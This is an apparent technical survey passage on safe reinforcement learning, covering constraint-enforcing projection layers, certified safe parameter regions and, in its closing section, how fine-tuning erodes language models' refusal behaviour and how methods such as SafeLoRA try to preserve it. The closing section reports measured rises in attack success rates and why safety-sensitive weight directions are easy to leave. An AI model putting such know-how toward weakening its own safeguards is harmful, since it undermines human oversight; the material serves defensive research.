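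The two versions differ for deterministic policies that learn from a critic of actions, as in TD3. If the projection is in the environment, a perfect critic would give (1.5, 0.2) and (3, 0.2) the same value, and its slope between them would be zero. A trained critic's errors can leave a slope that happens to help. If the projection is in the policy, the derivative in that direction is zero however accurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm in the policy version.

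The usual fix is to penalise the distance between the proposed and the projected action. A penalty of w‖u − u_safe‖² is 0.25w for (1.5, 0.2) and 4w for (3, 0.2), so training again pushes the policy towards the safe set. In the environment version, designers subtract the penalty from the reward. In the policy version, they usually add it to the training loss for each action. This second penalty can bring a proposal to the boundary but no further, because it is zero inside the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a penalty critic, which predicts all the future penalties that follow from an action. It can move the policy into the interior, where later actions are less likely to need correcting. OptLayer, introduced by Pham and colleagues in 2018, makes two updates in turn, one for the proposed action with a penalty and one for the projected action.

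The four simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a battery and a heat pump in a building. The table gives average returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For the repaired versions, it gives the return with the best of four penalty weights.

| Task | Environment | Policy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, loss penalty | Policy, penalty critic |
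|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without repairs, the policy version did much worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. With repairs, it did at least as well as the penalised environment version on every task in the study's statistical tests. The penalty critic was better where good performance and safety went together. The simpler penalty was enough in the navigation task, where the best actions lie on the boundary because the shortest safe route runs close to the obstacles.

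The comparison somewhat favours the repaired versions, because choosing the best weight requires several training runs. The choice mattered a good deal. On the pendulum, the largest reward penalty lowered the environment version's return from −11.5 to −45.5. Individual results also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 in the navigation task. The policy version took 3.6 to 12.3 times as long to train, because it must differentiate the projection at every update.

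The A2C results suggest that randomness alone doesn't solve the aliasing problem. On the pendulum, A2C's return was −177 without a repair, −25 with the best reward penalty and −7 with the best loss penalty. In the navigation task, every repair made A2C worse. Its return fell from −19.5 to −56.1 with the largest reward penalty, and the filter's average number of corrections rose from 57 to 100. A plain filter in the environment is therefore a reasonable starting point, particularly when a good penalty weight is hard to find.

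### Closed formulas for linear constraints

A general-purpose optimiser at the end of a network is slow, and researchers have looked for layers that meet the constraints with less computation. For linear limits, HardNet, a layer developed by Min and Azizan, needs only one formula. Suppose the output y has to satisfy b_low ≤ Ay ≤ b_high, where A and both limits may depend on the network's input. Let r(y) list the amount by which y breaks each limit, with zeros for those it meets. HardNet outputs

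y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ r(y)

Suppose the limits are u₁ ≤ 1 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2, and the network outputs (2, −1), which breaks the first limit by 1 and meets the second. The nearest safe point is (1, −1), but HardNet's formula gives (1, 0). It changes both coordinates to keep u₁ + u₂ at 1. This moves the output parallel to the second limit's boundary, so correcting the first violation does not break the second limit.

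The output satisfies the limits for every input, apart from rounding error. Most of the layer's computation goes into solving one system of linear equations with as many unknowns as there are limits. Networks with this layer can still approximate any continuous function that meets the limits. Aliasing remains, though in a different direction, since (3, −2) also becomes (1, 0).

HardNet's formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so the number of two-sided limits cannot exceed the number of outputs. A vehicle that controls only braking and steering could have at most two. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the limits are linearly dependent, the formula's result can fall outside the safe set.

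CAffNet accepts any number of linear limits, as long as at least one output satisfies them all. When a proposal is unsafe, CAffNet takes each small group of limits in turn, finds a point where all the limits in the group hold with equality, and discards the point if it breaks any other limit. It then outputs the remaining point nearest to the proposal. At least one point always remains, because every non-empty set with flat sides has a corner, edge or face that consists of all the points where the limits in one such group hold with equality.

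CAffNet can also learn where on the boundary to place the action. If the limits in a group don't fully determine the action, a second network chooses a movement along the boundary. In the earlier example with u₁ ≤ 1, the proposal (2, 0) can become (1, w) for any w, and training can set w to 0.5, which gives the best safe action. With w = 0, the layer reduces to ordinary projection.

The drawback of this generality is that the number of groups grows quickly, from 55 with 10 limits and 2 outputs to about 19 trillion with 100 limits and 10 outputs. A closed formula can therefore still be slow to evaluate. Zhao and colleagues report no violations in their experiments, and a mean squared error 73% lower than that of a network trained with penalties.

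### Iterating towards a convex set

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) is designed for larger problems. It computes the nearest point in a convex set by splitting the set into two simpler ones. To impose l ≤ Cy ≤ u, it adds a variable y_aux and requires both y_aux = Cy and l ≤ y_aux ≤ u. Projecting onto the set defined by either condition takes a single formula. The Douglas–Rachford algorithm alternates between the two projections, keeping a running correction so that it approaches the nearest point that satisfies both conditions.

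Suppose a single output has to lie between 0 and 1, and the network proposes 3. With one choice of the algorithm's settings, its successive outputs are 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. The error halves each time, but the output is still slightly above the limit whenever the algorithm stops. In general, Πnet satisfies equality constraints exactly after any number of iterations, but it satisfies inequalities only approximately, with more iterations giving any accuracy the user wants. The proof of convergence requires some output to satisfy the constraints with room to spare.

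The method handles linear limits, limits on the length of a vector and several other convex constraints. For training, Grontas and colleagues differentiate the equation that holds once the iteration has converged, so they don't have to store every step. They train with the projection in place because adding it to a finished network can make the results worse. This addresses the first drawback of projection, since the network learns which proposals lead to good projected outputs, but the gradient across the boundary is still zero.

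Grontas and colleagues compared Πnet with DC3, an earlier method that reduces constraint violations by taking gradient steps. The test problems had up to 1,000 variables, 500 equality constraints and 500 inequalities. A solution counted as optimal if it broke no constraint by more than 0.001 and came within 5% of the best objective value. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of problems after 50 passes through the training data. DC3 was trained for 1,000 passes, but its violations on the large problems were, in their view, unacceptable for any practical use. DC3 was slightly faster once trained, and both were much faster than a conventional solver. A version of the network with a general-purpose projection layer took about 14 hours to train on the large problems.

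Πnet was also used to plan routes for several vehicles at once, keeping every route within limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. The constraints did not include collision avoidance, because the set of collision-free routes is non-convex. These layers guarantee only that outputs lie in the set the designer supplies, so the vehicles could have met every constraint and still hit each other. Using a convex subset of the true safe set would prevent collisions but exclude some safe routes.

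### Mapping every output into the interior

Soft-radial projection addresses aliasing by pulling every proposal in a straight line towards a point strictly inside the safe set, so that the result is also strictly inside. For example, if the boundary is at a distance of 1 from that point and the layer maps a distance of d to d/(1 + d), proposals at 1.5 and 3 become 0.6 and 0.75 instead of both becoming 1, so the gradient is never exactly zero.

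The layer's slope at distance d is 1/(1 + d)², which becomes small for distant proposals, about 0.06 at a distance of 3 and 0.0001 at 99. The layer also changes proposals that were already safe, moving 0.5 to 0.33. Its output can approach the boundary but not reach it, and the network has to propose 99 to output 0.99. This is a disadvantage in tasks like the navigation example, where the best actions lie on the boundary.

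The guarantee is exact if the set is convex and the designer knows an interior point for every input. With linear limits, finding the distance to the boundary takes one division per limit. RAYEN, an older method, also scales outputs towards an interior point, but it requires a lot of computation in advance and a safe set that stays the same for every input, whereas a moving vehicle's safe action set changes with its speed and position.

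### Nonlinear constraints

None of these formulas applies directly when the constraints are curved in a way that makes the set non-convex. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, replace such constraints by their straight-line approximations at the current output, take a step, and repeat. With J for the matrix of the constraints' slopes, each step is

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y)

This is HardNet's formula with an added damping term, εI. Without damping, the step must run parallel to the boundaries of all the constraints that already hold, and if the boundaries are curved, it may never reach the safe set. Damping allows some movement across those boundaries and keeps steps short enough for the approximation to remain useful.

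Suppose an obstacle occupies the positions from −1 to 1 on a line, so safety requires y² ≥ 1. With ε = 0.3, a proposal of 0.1 moves to 0.68 and then to 1.02, which is safe. A proposal of 0 never moves, because the slope of y² is zero there.

The convergence theorem rules out such points by assumption. It considers half the sum of the squared violations and proves that this quantity shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, under three conditions:

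- The slope of this quantity changes at a rate of at most L.
- The slope is never small while the violation is large.
- The constraints themselves change at a bounded rate.

The damping ε must also be greater than L/2. These conditions guarantee convergence towards the safe set, but a violation may remain after a finite number of steps.

Goertzen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to plan 10 steps ahead and drive around an elliptical obstacle. The problem had 50 variables and 80 constraints, and the layer took 500 steps for each plan. They ran the method, DC3 and a network trained using penalties from 100 starting positions. In the table, excess cost is relative to a conventional solver's plan.

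| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess cost | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Largest violation of the motion equations | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Largest violation of the control limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation of the obstacle constraint | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ came closest to the solver's objective value and had the smallest violations of the control limits and the obstacle constraint, but it did not remove violations entirely. The theorem does not seem to cover this experiment, so the low violations are an empirical result for this robot. The obstacle constraint has zero slope at the centre of the ellipse, as in the example above. Also, with the motion equations as written, L is at least 2, so the theorem requires ε above 1, but the experiment used 0.3. The method also takes substantial computation to run, since every step solves a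 system with one equation per constraint, and Goertzen and colleagues leave faster updates to future work.

### Making the policy affine near the unsafe set

POLICEd RL, a method from 2024, makes the policy affine in a buffer region next to the unsafe set and checks that the policy steers away from that set everywhere in the buffer. The method needs no correction while the system is running.

A ReLU network, whose units output either their weighted input or zero, is affine in any region where no unit switches between the two. The method builds on POLICE, which uses the corners of a chosen convex region to adjust the network's layers so that the whole network is affine within that region. The network can remain as complicated as before outside it.

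Suppose the vehicle must stay below 10 metres per second while driving downhill, and the slope adds between 0 and 1 metre per second squared to its acceleration. The buffer covers speeds from 9 to 10 and all slopes in this range, so it is a rectangle. Inside it, the policy's command is an affine function of the speed and the slope, and so is the resulting acceleration. An affine function on a rectangle reaches its maximum at a corner, so if the vehicle slows down at all four corners, it slows down everywhere in the buffer, and a vehicle that enters at 9 can't reach 10.

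This guarantee covers the system's behaviour over time, whereas HardNet, CAffNet and Πnet only ensure that each output lies in a given set. It still depends on the model. If the true motion is not quite affine, the vehicle has to slow down at each corner by more than the modelling error. The buffer also has to be wide enough that the vehicle can't jump across it between two decisions. With decisions once a second and an acceleration of 3, it could go from 8.9 to 11.9 without choosing an action inside the buffer.

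Running the policy takes the same compute as running the ordinary network, but the number of corners doubles with each state variable. A box in 10 variables has 1,024 corners, and one in 30 has more than a billion. The affine region also limits what the policy can do near the boundary, where the best actions lay in the navigation task in Markgraf and colleagues' study.

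## Safe parameter sets that can be certified

A safety filter has to correct actions for as long as the system runs. Engineers can instead show in advance that every policy within some range of parameters is safe, and then keep training within that range. The safe parameter set contains all the parameter values for which the resulting policy satisfies the safety specification:

Θ_safe = {θ : g(θ) ≤ 0}

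As before, g measures unsafe behaviour relative to a limit, and the safe set contains every parameter setting that keeps this behaviour within the limit. Engineers seldom know the whole set, but they can sometimes prove that a region T lies inside it. A certificate is such a proof, or a sound computed bound that establishes the same thing. Engineers can then project the result of any update into T, and the policy will be safe whatever data or algorithm produced the update. Mislabelled or malicious training data could still make the policy useless at its task.

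A region that contains only the current parameters also qualifies, but it rules out learning. The region has to be large enough to contain better policies, which is easiest for controllers with few parameters.

### Updating a predictive controller

A predictive controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, improve such a controller through reinforcement learning. Their model is linear, with a term w for everything that it gets wrong:

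s′ = As + Ba + b + w, with Mw ≤ m

M and m define the set of deviations that the controller allows for when it checks its plans against the constraints, so it is safe if the set contains every deviation that can occur. M and m are part of θ, along with the weights in the controller's objective. Each update solves

minimise ψ(θ) subject to Mw ≤ m for every recorded deviation w

where ψ is the usual learning objective, such as the squared error in Q-learning.

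Suppose the delivery vehicle's speed after each second has differed from the model's prediction by between −0.3 and 0.4 metres per second. M and m are permitted only if their interval contains both numbers. With several state variables, a set with a few flat sides cannot fit the recorded deviations closely in every direction. Engineers usually choose the smallest set that contains all the deviations, but Zanon and Gros let the learning algorithm choose the one that gives the best performance, even if it is larger overall.

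Only the outermost deviations matter, because if Mw ≤ m holds at two points, it holds everywhere between them. The vehicle can therefore discard a deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. This saves a lot of storage, but only while A and B stay fixed. Changing either would change every past deviation, and the engineers would need the complete record to recalculate them.

The certificate also depends on which deviations have been recorded. Zanon and Gros point out that without further assumptions, no finite set of samples can guarantee that a bounded set contains all future deviations. If the vehicle's deviations are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, the next one has a 2/(n + 1) probability of falling outside the range of the previous n, or about 0.2% after 1,000. When this happens, the controller enlarges the set at once, which may leave no plan that meets the constraints. To keep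 the controller running, Zanon and Gros let it exceed the state constraints but penalise this heavily, so those constraints are no longer hard in this situation. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019) applies the same restriction to policy-gradient steps and describes the permitted parameters as safe only given the data observed so far.

Even certified parameters can cause an accident if the controller switches to them at the wrong moment. Suppose that, under the new parameters, the controller never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second then needs 12.5 metres to stop, so the controller can safely switch 20 metres before the line but not 10 metres before it.

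*Learning for MPC with Stability & Safety Guarantees* (Gros and Zanon, 2020) shows this in a system with a single state variable s, which an action a changes to s′ = 1.1s + 0.1a plus a little noise. The original controller can apply an action of up to 9 and can recover from any state between −8.9 and 0.1. Learning reaches the best parameters in one update, but they limit the action to 4.5, so the new controller can recover only from states between −4.4 and 0.1. Without noise, the original controller's strongest action moves the state from −8 to −7.9, while the new controller's moves it to −8.35, further from the target.

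Gros and Zanon prove that the system stays safe throughout learning if every set of parameters is safe and each update happens in a state that the new controller can handle. This holds with at least the probability that the model covers all real deviations. The system can run the old and new controllers' planning problems in parallel and switch as soon as the new one has a solution. Because it may never have one, they also shorten the update if the wait is too long. They prove that with a short enough update, the system will almost certainly switch eventually, provided that the model is right and the system has some randomness. Alternatively, training can consider only updates that work from every possible next state. In their example, this allowed an update at every step, but the system took longer to reach its best operating point.

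### Enlarging a safe set by experiment

Without a model, engineers can test parameters on the real system, but the tests have to be safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) adapts an algorithm called SafeOpt to this problem. The algorithm starts from one parameter setting known to be safe, runs the system with it and measures its performance J. A setting counts as safe if J is at least a threshold J_min, on the grounds that an unstable controller usually performs far worse over a long enough run.

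From the tests so far, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the performance of every other setting. The certified set is

S = {θ : μ(θ) − βσ(θ) ≥ J_min}

with β = 2 in the experiments. SafeOpt only tests settings in S, and only those that might be the best or might enlarge S. A setting might enlarge S if a result at the top of its predicted range would bring at least one more setting into S. Among these candidates, SafeOpt chooses the one whose performance is most uncertain.

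In an invented example with one parameter, the model initially predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. The correlation k between the performance of two settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2), and J_min is 0. The first test gives J = 2 with no measurement noise. At a distance d from the tested setting, the prediction has a mean of 2k and a standard deviation of √(1 − k²), so the lower bound is 2k − 2√(1 − k²). The bound is at least J_min up to d = 0.83. At d = 3, where the test is almost uninformative, it is −1.98.

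The certified set therefore grows outwards from settings that SafeOpt has already tested. It cannot jump to a separate safe region if the unsafe gap is wide compared with the distance over which the tests are informative, so Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the goal as the "safely reachable optimum". This limit does not affect the performance of the two-weight braking controller, because weights of −2 and −2 give the same braking as 2 and 2. But if a vehicle starts by passing an obstacle on the left, SafeOpt would never find that passing on the right is quicker.

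Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the controller of a real quadrotor in this way without a failure in their experiments. The guarantee holds with high probability and only if the statistical model is right. If performance changes more abruptly than the assumed correlation allows, S can contain unsafe settings. Even with a correct model, a normally distributed value falls more than two standard deviations below its mean about 2.3% of the time.

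SafeOpt also becomes impractical as parameters are added. With 100 possible values for each, two parameters have 10,000 combinations and ten have 10²⁰. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, reduce the number of tests by treating performance as a sum of functions of a few parameters each. They also replace the computationally demanding search for settings that might enlarge S with a rule based on the boundary of S. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) describes a variant that keeps SafeOpt's confidence intervals but selects new settings with a particle swarm, which moves many candidates at once. These methods are designed for controllers with a moderate number of parameters, far fewer than even a small neural network has.

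### Boxes in weight space

For neural networks, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a locally invariant domain. This is a connected region T of weights that contains the current ones and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ scores the network's behaviour on an input x with correct answer y, and lower scores are better. In the paper's experiments, the average of φ is the error rate, so the certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy on a task the network has already learned. The paper defines the ideal region as the largest one that meets this condition, because a larger region can only improve the best result available on the next task.

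Finding the largest safe region is intractable if it can have any shape, so the regions used are mainly boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit. Projection onto a box is very simple and is called clamping. It raises any weight below its lower limit to that limit, lowers any weight above its upper limit to that limit, and leaves the others unchanged.

In a toy example, a network has output f = w₁w₂, both weights are currently 1, and the requirement is f ≤ 1.5. If each weight can move by up to h in either direction, the largest output is (1 + h)². The largest symmetric box that meets the requirement therefore has a half-width of √1.5 − 1, or about 0.22. If training proposes weights of 1.5 and 0.9, clamping them to this box gives 1.22 and 0.9, with an output of 1.10.

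With ten weights multiplied together, all starting at 1, the half-width falls to about 0.04, because small increases in all ten compound. The box also excludes many safe settings, such as (3, 0.4), where the output is only 1.2. It can't be extended to include that setting, because any box that contains both (1, 1) and (3, 0.4) also contains (3, 1), where the output is 3. However, the box doesn't have to be symmetric, so each limit is worth adjusting separately. Both weights could go as low as −1.22 without the output exceeding 1.5, which would make the box's area about 30 times larger.

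Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation to bound the outputs of a real network. They start with an input and the permitted range of every weight in the first layer, and calculate a range for each unit that is certain to contain all its possible values. They then pass both ends of this range through the activation function, which must be monotonic, meaning it never decreases as its input grows. The resulting ranges are the inputs to the next layer, and the process repeats until it reaches the output. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

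In a classifier, the worst case for an example combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for all the others. If the correct class still has the highest score, every parameter setting in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass this test is a lower bound on the accuracy of every network in the box.

The bound can be much too pessimistic, because the method does not track how values depend on each other. Suppose a hidden unit's value is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the output subtracts this value from itself. The true output is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.4 to 0.4. The method also assumes the worst weights separately for each example, although a single network cannot have the worst weights for all of them at once. These errors accumulate with depth and width. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that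 in deep networks, the limits on the early layers may become so tight that those layers are effectively frozen.

They search for a large box with a Lagrange multiplier λ, maximising

size(T) + λ(δ − average worst-case error)

over the limits of the box while adjusting λ. Accuracy changes in jumps, so during the search they replace it with the average probability that the network gives to the correct class. The oscillation and overshoot that affect Lagrangian training are less of a problem here, because the certificate does not depend on the search having converged. Once it stops, they calculate the worst-case accuracy over the resulting box, and this figure is the certificate.

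A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one test, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task had appeared early. Later steps seemed mostly to widen the limits on weights that barely affect the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes as the box grows and certify each one. During later training, they clamp the weights to the nearest box or to the one that gives the lowest loss on the current data.

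InterContiNet, a method from 2022, also keeps weights within intervals. As Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe it, it starts with wide intervals that may be unsafe and shrinks them until they meet an accuracy threshold. It looks for any valid box, not the largest, and its intervals tend to collapse. In a timing test on two tasks, finding the box took 13 seconds with their method and 52 with InterContiNet. The whole training run took 43 seconds with their method and 70 with InterContiNet, compared with 16 for ordinary training without a certificate.

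### Certified updates in practice

The experiments trained a network on one task, certified a box of parameters for that task, and then trained the network on further tasks inside the box. When there were several tasks in sequence, the network had to stay within the boxes for all the earlier ones, so the permitted region could only shrink. The tests differed considerably in how much of the network they updated.

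| Test | Weights updated inside the box | Certified quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, in five pairs | The whole network (two convolutional layers and one dense layer) | Accuracy on earlier pairs |
| Photographs, in five pairs of classes | Only the classifier on top of a ResNet-18 image network | Accuracy on earlier pairs |
| Hate speech, from one dataset to five others | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model | Balanced accuracy on the first dataset |
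| Sentiment, from English to other languages | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model | Balanced accuracy on English |

(For the photographs, the main text of *Provably Safe Model Updates* describes this classifier as the final linear layer, and the appendix describes it as a small multilayer network.)

On the digits, the box method was competitive in accuracy with standard methods for preventing forgetting, which have no guarantee. But when the network had to distinguish all the digits seen so far, every method became less accurate as the number of tasks grew. On the photographs, the box method was more accurate than the others at telling animals from vehicles as new kinds of each appeared, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved.

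The hate-speech test used embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text, from five commercial and open models. Keeping updates inside the box sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new dataset, but in some cases accuracy matched or beat that of a baseline without a certificate. The certificates often guaranteed that the classifier would keep a substantial part of its original accuracy. In the sentiment test, accuracy was close to that of a method that penalises changes to important weights, and occasionally better, and the certificates were again useful.

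These results provide little evidence about whether a whole language model can be certified. In a single linear layer, no weight multiplies another, so interval bounds for each example are exact. The certificate also covers only the small classifier. Methods that restrict a language model's own weights generally have no such certificate.

How much a network can learn inside the box depends heavily on which weights are free to move. In a two-task digit experiment, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary box. It rose to about 39% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first task. When they used a sample of data from the second task to choose which weights to leave free, accuracy reached 73% with 82.5% of the weights frozen. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points. The certificate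 holds for any next task, but choosing a box that leaves enough room to learn that task may require knowing something about it in advance.

### Certifying from a sample

The worst-case error over a box is an average over a finite sample, and the sample may be easier than the data the network will meet later. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality. For errors between 0 and 1 and N independent examples, the true average is below δ with confidence 1 − β if the average on the sample is at most

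δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is about 3.9 percentage points, so the box's worst-case error on the sample must be at most 6.1% to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%. The replay version draws 200 examples from each earlier task, which would raise the correction to 8.7 percentage points.

If the engineers choose the box before they see the sample, the correction covers every setting in the box at once, because the calculation takes the worst case for each example. Later training can then choose weights inside the box by any method, even one that uses the same 1,000 examples.

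The correction is not valid if those examples are also used to choose the box, because the search adjusts the box's limits until the error on the sample is low enough. The sample is then no longer a fair test. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues specify an evaluation set that training has not used, but their listed procedure for learning a series of tasks uses the same data to train the network and to find the box.

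One could try to allow for the selection by making the correction hold for every candidate at once. In the language-model tests, the search ran for 700 steps and saved a box every 20, giving 35 boxes. Replacing β with β/35 raises the correction from 0.039 to 0.057. This larger correction is valid for 35 boxes fixed in advance, but not for boxes that the search shaped using the sample. Covering every box that the search could have produced would make the correction too large to be useful. For a layer with 1,000 weights and limits stored as 16-bit numbers, it would be about 3.3, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

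The remedy is to find the boxes with one sample and certify them with another. With 1,000 fresh examples, the correction is again 0.039 for a single box, or 0.057 for all 35. The certificate still bounds only the average error, so the network can fail on some inputs. It also applies only to data from the same distribution as the sample, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for inputs on which the network fails.

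### A new safe region at every update

In the two-weight example, a fixed box rules out (3, 0.4), although training could reach it by a safe route. If training lowered w₂ to 0.4 and then raised w₁ to 3, the output would never exceed 1.2. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) proposes SCPO, which can follow such routes because it builds a new safe region around the current weights at every update.

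SCPO starts from a simple backup controller that engineers have shown to be safe. It adds the output of a neural network to the backup controller's action. The network's final-layer weights start at zero, so the combined policy at first behaves exactly like the backup. SCPO calculates the safety function g(θ) from simulated runs. It can do this for any weights θ and does not need the gradient of g, which may be unavailable.

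The method assumes that g is smooth. For a change Δ in the weights, g may differ from its straight-line approximation by at most (ℓ/2)‖Δ‖². SCPO keeps a record of recent changes Δ₁, …, Δₘ and the value gᵢ that each one would give, measured from the current weights. It considers only combinations of these changes, Δ = ξ₁Δ₁ + … + ξₘΔₘ. For any such combination within the radius where the smoothness assumption holds,

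g(θ + Δ) ≤ g(θ) + Σ ξᵢ(gᵢ − g(θ)) + (ℓ/2)(‖Δ‖² + Σ |ξᵢ| ‖Δᵢ‖²)

The middle term predicts the effect of the combination from the recorded changes. The last term allows for curvature, both along the new step and in the recorded values used for the prediction. SCPO chooses the combination closest to the ordinary gradient step for which the right-hand side is at most zero, with a separate bound for each safety condition. This optimisation problem is convex and has only m unknowns, however many weights the network has.

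Suppose g is −0.5 at the current weights, and the proposed step has length 1 and would raise g to 0.3. If this is the only recorded change and ℓ = 0.2, the condition becomes

−0.5 + 0.8ξ + 0.1(ξ² + ξ) ≤ 0

The largest permitted ξ is about 0.52, so SCPO takes roughly half the step. Without the allowance for curvature, it would take 62.5%.

Safety then follows by induction. The starting policy is safe. Whenever the current policy is safe, making no change satisfies the condition, so the problem always has a solution, and that solution gives another safe policy. Cao and colleagues also prove that any non-zero update points in a direction that improves the training objective, so a line search can shorten the update until the objective improves, without losing safety. But SCPO is conservative because it can only combine directions it has already tried, and Cao and colleagues name this as its main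 limitation.

Cao and colleagues tested SCPO on two small problems. In one, a network had to learn the curve sin x + sin 3x + sin 7x while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4 for every x from −3 to 3, although the curve goes outside these limits. The network trained with SCPO followed the curve where it stayed within these limits and levelled off at the limit elsewhere, with no violations. A network trained with a fixed penalty broke the limit.

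The other problem was to control the position and velocity of an object with a limited force. The policy learned to imitate a deliberately harmful expert, whose aggressive and erratic actions failed to stabilise the object from many starting points. SCPO moved the policy towards the expert's behaviour but preserved the region from which the backup controller could bring the object to rest.

In practice, SCPO does not satisfy the conditions of its own proof. The proof requires a value of ℓ that is large enough everywhere near the current weights, which is difficult to calculate for a neural network. Cao and colleagues estimate ℓ from the steepest change in g between recorded samples, which is not an upper bound on curvature. SCPO therefore evaluates g again at the new weights before accepting them. If the result is unsafe, it increases ℓ and recalculates the update. Safety depends on this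 final check, and the estimate of ℓ mainly affects how many attempts an update needs.

That check covers a finite set of scenarios, but the stability proof requires the safety conditions to hold in every state of the region. In the curve-fitting problem, SCPO checked 64 evenly spaced values of x. If the learned curve bent as sharply as the target could, it might rise about 0.07 above the limit between two neighbouring values that both met it. In this one-dimensional problem, engineers could close the gap by limiting how sharply the curve bends. For a robot with many state variables, the same spacing would require far too many scenarios, so Cao and colleagues select safety-critical ones and leave the best way of choosing them to future work. SCPO also has to evaluate the unprojected gradient step, which may be unsafe, so these trials need a simulator, and the result's reliability depends on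 the simulator's accuracy.

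## Safe regions in the weights of language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it further on examples of one task. Even when every example is harmless, the model may refuse fewer harmful requests afterwards. The certified boxes in the previous section covered only small networks or a single layer on top of a frozen model. To keep a whole language model within safe weights during fine-tuning, developers have to use tests and gradients to infer which weights are safe.

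The damage that fine-tuning does to safety varies widely. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 1.5% before fine-tuning. Training on school mathematics problems raised it to 7.6% after five passes through the data and 14.5% after twenty. Training on database queries raised it to 28.5% after five passes and 45.0% after twenty.

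*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored models' harmfulness from 1 to 5. Training all the weights on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, which trains a pair of thin matrices and adds their product to the original weights, the Llama model scored 1.10, so the harmless training had no measurable effect on it.

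Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, write the aim as a constrained problem. For original weights W₀ and a change Δ, it is

minimise L_task(W₀ + Δ) subject to L_safe(W₀ + Δ) ≤ L_safe(W₀) + ε

where L_safe is the model's loss on examples of refusing harmful requests. Most methods do not solve this problem directly. They restrict or penalise certain directions of Δ and then test whether the model still refuses.

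### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues introduced the safety basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They moved a model's weights in random directions and found that it stayed safe up to a certain distance, beyond which safety fell sharply. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, define the basin for two random directions d₁ and d₂, each of length 1, as the set of distances (α, β) within stated limits for which

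S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂) ≤ S_threshold

Here S measures harmfulness, usually as the attack success rate. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* also proposes the VISAGE score, which is the average safety margin of the models sampled along such directions. Four aligned models had attack success rates between 0.19% and 2.5% on 520 prompts, so an ordinary test hardly distinguished them. VISAGE is meant to show which of them fine-tuning is more likely to damage.

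Random directions are a poor guide to the directions that training takes. For small changes, Springer and colleagues approximate the loss of safety by ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is TRPO's matrix H calculated on safety examples. They prove that a random step of length η among n weights has an expected loss of about

η² Tr(F) / 2n

where Tr(F) is the total curvature over all directions. Suppose that only one direction in a model with 7 billion weights affects safety. A step along that direction does 7 billion times as much damage as the average random step of the same length. To do equal damage, the random step would have to be about 84,000 times as long. Sampling a few hundred more directions would not help, because almost all of them would miss the sensitive one too.

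A wide basin therefore shows that the model tolerates random noise in its weights. Training moves the weights along gradients, which are not random directions, so it can leave the safe region much sooner than the basin's width suggests.

### Staying near the alignment direction

One way to choose directions is to subtract the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned version. The difference records what alignment training changed. SafeLoRA, a method from 2024, takes a LoRA update after fine-tuning and projects it into a subspace derived from this difference. If the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, such a projection is

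Δ → UUᵀΔ

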